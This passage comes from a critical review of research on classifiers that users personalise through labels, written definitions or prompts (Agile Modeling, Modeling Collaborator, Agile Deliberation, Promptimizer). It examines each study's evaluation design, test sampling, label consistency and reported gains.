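Each concept had a single user, so the study can't separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the person. The effect of the person can be large. In *Agile Deliberation*, a study of a later system for people whose concept is still vague, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) gave "healthy food" to two groups of about four or five people, who all started from the same name and short description. Measured against each person's own labels, a zero-shot classifier averaged an F1 of 0.48 in one group and 0.82 in the other. It found nearly all the positives in both, but its precision was 0.33 in the first group and 0.73 in the second, whose members had a broader idea of healthy food.

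With a different volunteer, "healthy dish" might have been classed as an easy concept. That would matter a great deal, because much of the user's lead on the hard concepts comes from it. Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between participants are meaningful only with enough participants per concept.

Nobody checked whether the users' own labels were consistent, either. Toubal and colleagues call the user's labels 100% accurate, which is true by definition if whatever she answers counts as correct. But people can change their minds while rating. Stretcu and colleagues mention that some participants discovered or clarified parts of their concept as they went along, so a user's first labels may reflect a different version of the concept than her test ratings do. Wang and colleagues point out that even experts label inconsistently as they see more examples. Inel, Draws and Aroyo raise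 a similar concern about datasets in general, which researchers usually collect only once even though the labels may not stay representative over time.

Each user could have rated 100 images a second time in about three minutes. Comparing the two sets of ratings would have shown how closely any classifier could be expected to match that user, and whether a gap of 0.03 between user and crowd is larger than the user's own inconsistency.

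### How the test images were chosen

Stretcu and colleagues picked the test images by model score. For each model they divided the scores from 0 to 1 into ten equal bands, took 20 images from each band, and merged the selections. As a result, about 44% of the test images are positives, although most of the concepts occur in fewer than 0.1% of the images in the collection.

The share of positives makes a big difference to precision. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. Among 100,000 images of which 45% are positives, it accepts 36,000 positives and 2,750 negatives, so its precision is about 93%. If only 0.1% are positives, it accepts 80 positives and 4,995 negatives, and precision drops to 1.6%. The chef would have to look through more than 60 accepted pictures, on average, to find one gourmet dish.

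The second figure is too pessimistic, because the negatives in the test set are unusually difficult. A reasonable classifier scores nearly all of the collection close to zero, but the test set took no more images from the lowest score band than from any other. As a result, at least one model had scored many of the test negatives as likely members of the concept. A classifier that wrongly accepts 5% of these negatives will accept a far smaller share of ordinary web images. If that share were 0.1%, precision in the example would be 44%. Nobody measured the real share, so the study does not show how many unwanted pictures the chef would find in her search results.

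Stretcu and colleagues explain in an appendix why they rejected other ways of testing the classifiers. No user can label 100 million images, and a random sample small enough to label would contain almost no positives. Testing on some of the user's training ratings would save her work, but those images come from the same selection as the training data and would make the classifier look too good. Weighting each test image by the number of images its band represents would remove the bias in principle, but the lowest band is so large that a single mistake there would outweigh everything else. They acknowledge that their own method gives too much influence to images from sparsely filled bands and may favour models that make similar predictions.

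These are good reasons for using the sampled test set to compare classifiers, since all of them are tested on the same images, but weaker reasons for using it alone. Stretcu and colleagues also considered checking the precision of each model's 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images, but decided against it because the right cut-off differs between concepts and the check doesn't give a full precision-recall curve. It would have worked well as a supplement, because rating the top 100 results takes a user three minutes and those are the pictures the chef would see.

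The ImageNet21k simulation partly fills this gap, because its test set contains images from all 21,000 classes and each class is rare. If the average did rise from about 0.20 to 0.40 there, the procedure still helps when positives are scarce, at least for categories with fixed labels.

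## Can a language model take over the labelling, and what is left for the user?

A language model can label most of the images once the user has defined her concept in words. Writing that definition is harder, because many people work out what they mean only while looking at examples. Krishna co-authored Modeling Collaborator (2024), which labels images from a written definition, and Agile Deliberation (2025), which helps the user write one.

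### Modeling Collaborator

People can often break a vague concept into plain conditions. The chef might say that a dish must contain tuna, that seared ahi probably counts, and that tins and sandwiches don't. Toubal and colleagues built Modeling Collaborator to label images from a description of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. PaLM 2, a language model, lists the attributes that an image must have and those that rule it out. If the user has given only a name, PaLM 2 first drafts a description, which she can edit.
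2. PaLM 2 turns the attributes into short questions, such as "is the food tuna".
3. For each image, the vision-language model PaLI-X answers the questions, and a version of the same model writes a detailed caption.
4. PaLM 2 uses the answers and the caption to label the image as positive or negative, and gives reasons. A single excluded attribute is enough for a negative label.

Running all this on 100 million images would cost too much, so the system labels about 3,000 images per concept and trains a small network on frozen embeddings, as in Agile Modeling. It also runs the rounds of active learning without the user. She rates only 100 images, and the system uses her ratings to choose among six variants of the labelling procedure. Toubal and colleagues added the variants because the full procedure could make the labels worse for simple concepts such as "cat".

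The language model saves the user about 500 ratings, or 14 minutes at the speed of the 2023 participants, minus the time the user spends on the description. Toubal and colleagues describe a larger saving, from 2,000 labelled images to 100, but the results table in the Modeling Collaborator paper lists about 600 training images for the user. Even with the test set included, the 2023 users rated far fewer than 2,000. Toubal and colleagues also say that 2,000 ratings take 30 minutes, but at the 2023 participants' speed they would take 56.

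On the easy concepts, classifiers trained on the machine's labels had an average AUC PR of 0.73, against 0.76 for those trained on the user's. On the hard concepts, both averaged 0.60, but only because of "hand pointing", where the machine's labels gave 0.81 and the user's 0.50. On the other six hard concepts, the machine's labels averaged 0.56 and the user's 0.61. The detailed questions don't explain the 0.81 on "hand pointing", because PaLI-X's labels were just as good when it only had to say whether each image showed the concept. Over all 14 concepts, the machine's labels averaged 0.66 and the user's 0.68, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the system outperforms Agile Modeling.

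The questions raised the classifier's score from 0.51 to 0.64 for "stop sign" and from 0.45 to 0.53 for "healthy dish", compared with labels from PaLI-X alone. Both concepts have unusual definitions, so it makes sense that a system does better with the definition than with just the name. But for "gourmet tuna", the full system's labels had the same precision, recall and F1 as PaLI-X's own answers.

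The system can also misread a definition. In one published example, the user's description excluded photos of the tuna fish itself, but the system rejected a gourmet dish containing tuna because "it is not a photo of the fish tuna itself".

Stop signs caused a different problem. The language model correctly rejected a sign drawn on paper, and its labels had an F1 of 0.81. But the small classifier trained on those labels scored an AUC PR of 0.64, compared with 0.70 for one trained on the user's labels. Toubal and colleagues blame the CLIP embeddings, which capture that a picture shows a stop sign but don't easily separate real signs from drawings. This can't be the whole explanation, since the classifier trained on the user's labels also used CLIP embeddings.

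Toubal and colleagues also tried the system on Hateful Memes, a public dataset with fixed labels. A small classifier trained on 7,000 machine-labelled memes had a higher F1 than one trained on 8,500 human-labelled memes (0.56 against 0.48), but a lower accuracy (0.52 against 0.60). The first classifier's published precision and recall imply that about 48% of the test memes were hateful, so a program that labelled every meme as not hateful would have been about as accurate as that classifier.

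Human labels still helped when machine labels were plentiful. In another test with 4,000 training images, the classifier improved as the number labelled by the concept's owner rose from 0 to 2,000.

### Agile Deliberation

Modeling Collaborator depends on a good definition, and Wang and colleagues argue that users often don't have one yet. They interviewed five professional content moderators and studied 20 definitions that moderators had written. The moderators usually began with a rough outline and refined it when they came across borderline images. An industrial site turned into a park, for example, made them reconsider the boundary of "beautiful images". Finding such images took a long time because similarity search returned pictures that were close to the concept but easy to classify.

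Agile Deliberation begins with scoping. A language model splits the concept into at most three simpler ones, if it can, and suggests sub-concepts that might or might not belong. For "healthy food", these include smoothies, raw ingredients, and scenes in which food is not the main subject. The user looks at sample images for each and decides whether to include it, exclude it or drop it from the definition.

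The system then looks for borderline images. The language model writes search phrases for doubtful cases, such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings", and each search returns 50 to 100 images. The system removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by appearance. In round t, it picks the group m with the highest value of

μ(m) + β √(ln t / n(m)),

where μ(m) is how useful the group has been so far, n(m) is how often the user has seen it, and β sets how strongly the system favours rarely shown groups. Usefulness can mean, for example, the share of the classifier's errors that the user corrected. Suppose t = 4 and β = 0.5. A group that the user has seen three times, with an average usefulness of 0.5, scores 0.84. One that she has seen once, with a usefulness of 0.3, scores 0.89, so she sees that one next. From the chosen group, the system takes a handful of images that raise the same question,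 such as how much creamy sauce a healthy dish may have.

The user labels these images and sees the classifier's answers next to her own. Where they differ, she can explain why in a few words. The language model writes several new versions of the definition, and the system keeps the one whose classifier has the highest F1 on all her labels so far. She can then edit that definition by hand. One weakness of this rule is that labels from before she changed her mind count as much as later ones.

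Wang and colleagues dropped margin sampling because the classifier is now Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model prompted with the definition, instead of a small network trained on the user's labels. Such models can be confident about images that people find ambiguous and unsure about images that people find clear, so their confidence is a poor guide to which images the user should see. Agile Deliberation also chooses images for a new purpose, to make the user decide something about her concept.

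### Nine people and two concepts

Wang and colleagues tested the system with nine people from their own organization, none of them professional moderators. Each person had two 90-minute sessions, one with Agile Deliberation and one in which they searched for borderline images and edited the prompt by hand. They worked on a different concept each time, because someone who has already defined a concept can't define it afresh. The concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", which covers images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Participants spent about 45 minutes on the definition and then labelled 200 test images.

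The table shows average F1 scores. The zero-shot classifier used only the initial description, and Modeling Collaborator expanded it automatically.

| Concept | Method | Zero-shot | Modeling Collaborator | Participant's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play | By hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
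| Healthy food | By hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The comparison between Agile Deliberation and Modeling Collaborator is the most informative because it uses the same people and test labels. Involving the user added 0.06 for "paid to play" and 0.08 for "healthy food". The definitions worked mainly by making the classifier stricter. For "paid to play", precision rose from 0.35 to 0.57, while recall fell from 0.80 to 0.63.

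The evidence that Agile Deliberation beats working by hand is much weaker. For "healthy food", the model's zero-shot labels happened to roughly match what the people working by hand meant, so they had little to gain. The two groups' zero-shot scores differed by far more than any improvement in the study, and with only four or five people in each group, the result depends heavily on who is in which group. For "paid to play", where the groups started closer together, F1 rose by 0.11 with Agile Deliberation and by 0.08 by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

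That difference also disappeared when Wang and colleagues gave the finished definitions to two other vision-language models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the "paid to play" definitions from Agile Deliberation raised F1 by 0.06 and those written by hand raised it by 0.15. On the larger Qwen3-VL-30B, the gains were 0.10 and 0.12. Still, both kinds of definition helped on models for which nobody had tuned them. A user who switches to a better model can keep her definition, whereas a small network trained on CLIP embeddings works only with CLIP.

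All nine participants preferred Agile Deliberation, and they rated the effort it took at 3.11, compared with 4.67 for working by hand. When searching on their own, they tried about seven queries and often kept to one kind of borderline image. One participant kept looking for healthy food served with fried food. With the system, people also considered meals high in carbohydrates and dishes still being prepared. This suggests that the search for borderline images helps, but Wang and colleagues did not test it separately from the automatic rewriting, so either could explain the gains.

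### Labels, rules and prompts

Whether a user should label examples or describe what she wants is also a question for text. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared the options in a study without Krishna, although Leijie Wang led this work as well as Agile Deliberation. They asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments on gun control. Each participant first labelled 100 comments as a test set and then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools:

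- **Labels:** the participant marked comments to keep or remove, and the tool trained a simple classifier and picked the comments on which it was least certain.
- **Rules:** the participant listed words and phrases to block, with exceptions.
- **Prompts:** the participant described unwanted comments in plain language, with examples if they wished, and GPT-4 applied the description.

Prompts gave the best filters, with an average F1 0.141 higher than filters made from labels and 0.105 higher than those made from rules. Prompt-based filters reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average. Participants looked at 53 comments while writing prompts, compared with 133 for labels and 127 for rules, and seeing fewer comments matters when they are abusive.

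But accuracy was practically the same for all three tools. Recall was 0.232 higher for prompts than for rules, so of every 100 comments, prompts caught about eight more unwanted ones. For accuracy to stay level, they must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. Whether a user accepts that may depend on whether they worry more about seeing abuse or about silencing critics.

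After the first five minutes, participants struggled to improve their prompts. GPT-4 had trouble separating mild insults from serious attacks, and sometimes let through a comment that the participant had pasted into the prompt as an example. Some participants responded by turning their prompts into lists of banned words, and others added more examples. The label-based filters started out much worse but were still improving when time ran out. Fifteen minutes may therefore be too short to test labelling, especially since Agile Modeling users rated 600 images.

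Participants had no clear favourite among the tools. They found labelling easiest when they could recognize unwanted comments but not describe them, and they rated it less demanding than the other tools. Prompts suited people with clear, general preferences, such as avoiding calls for violence. Rules worked best for a specific topic, such as a recent bombing someone didn't want to read about.

### When the concept changes during the work

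*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) combines labels and prompts. The user writes a short description and labels 20 comments. To find comments worth labelling, the system classifies each one five times, shuffling their order each time, and picks those whose result varies. A language model then improves the prompt to fit the labels. Later, the user can choose a mistake and explain it, review a pattern of similar mistakes, or edit the description directly.

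In a lab study with 16 people, three rounds of such changes raised the average F1 from 0.710 to 0.756. Three rounds of fully automatic optimization, starting from the same filter, reached 0.749. All 16 people preferred to steer the changes themselves and felt that their filters were better, but their scores were barely higher than the automatic ones. Steering did let them choose which mistakes to fix and gave them a prompt they could understand.

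The study's performance measure may have hidden some of the benefit, because participants labelled the test comments before they built their filters. At least one of them later changed some of his other labels because he decided the filter should not have caught those comments. If people also changed their minds about comments like those in the test set, a filter that followed their new view would score lower.

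The Agile Deliberation study had the opposite problem. Its participants labelled the test images after spending 45 minutes working on a definition, so they may have learned to judge images by that definition. A higher F1 could therefore reflect a classifier that better matched the user's original judgement, a change in the user's judgement, or both. Asking people to label the same images before and after working on the definition would help separate these effects.

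Wang and colleagues also gave the system to ten YouTube creators for three weeks. The creators built 41 filters, 23 to moderate comments and 18 to find interesting ones, such as ideas for videos. One creator thought he knew what he wanted until he had to label examples, and then "realized I myself don't have very clearly formed preferences". *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports a similar effect. Its participants found it easier to state the limits of their criteria after labelling varied examples. In such cases, labelling helps users even if a model could predict most of their answers.

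The creators wanted close control over filters that publicly removed comments, but cared more about convenience when a filter only helped them find things to read. The language model cost an estimated $20 to $30 per person per week, even though the system initially loaded only the latest 1,000 comments. Cheaper models will reduce this cost, but a small classifier can still be worth training because it costs almost nothing to run.

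### Results with newer vision-language models

Better models have not made labels obsolete. Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, predicted how much individual people would like photographs and artworks. They used two recent open models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and sampled 200 people from each of two datasets. For each person u, they fitted a set of weights M_u so that

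M_u h(I) ≈ s,

where h(I) is a list of numbers from inside the model for image I, and s is the person's score. They fitted the weights on 10 or 100 of the person's ratings and tested them on 50 others.

This method is close to that of Agile Modeling, but it uses a newer frozen model and predicts a score instead of a yes or no. It clearly outperformed methods that used the model's written answers, including prompts with a few of the person's ratings as examples. People can show their taste in pictures more easily than they can describe it, so the result agrees with what the YouTube comment study found about labels. The models were fairly small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and a stronger one might learn more from examples in a prompt.

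Labels can also be used to improve a prompt instead of training a classifier. *ArtifactLens* (2026) describes a detector for visual errors in images that needs only hundreds of labels because it adapts a pretrained vision-language model. When a language model wrote the detector's prompts, most of them limited the vision-language model to errors it was confident about, which made detection worse. Asking for prompts with a full range of confidence thresholds fixed this. Visual errors are not a personal concept like the chef's, but she also has to choose how strict her classifier should be.

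Written rules alone still catch too much. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tests a filter that compares the text and images in a person's feed with rules the person has written. For one test persona, it caught 34 of 39 unwanted items but also blocked 29 that should have stayed, a precision of 0.54. The filter's instructions already forbade it to guess at hidden meanings. A user could go through the 63 blocked items in a few minutes and see where the rules need an exception.
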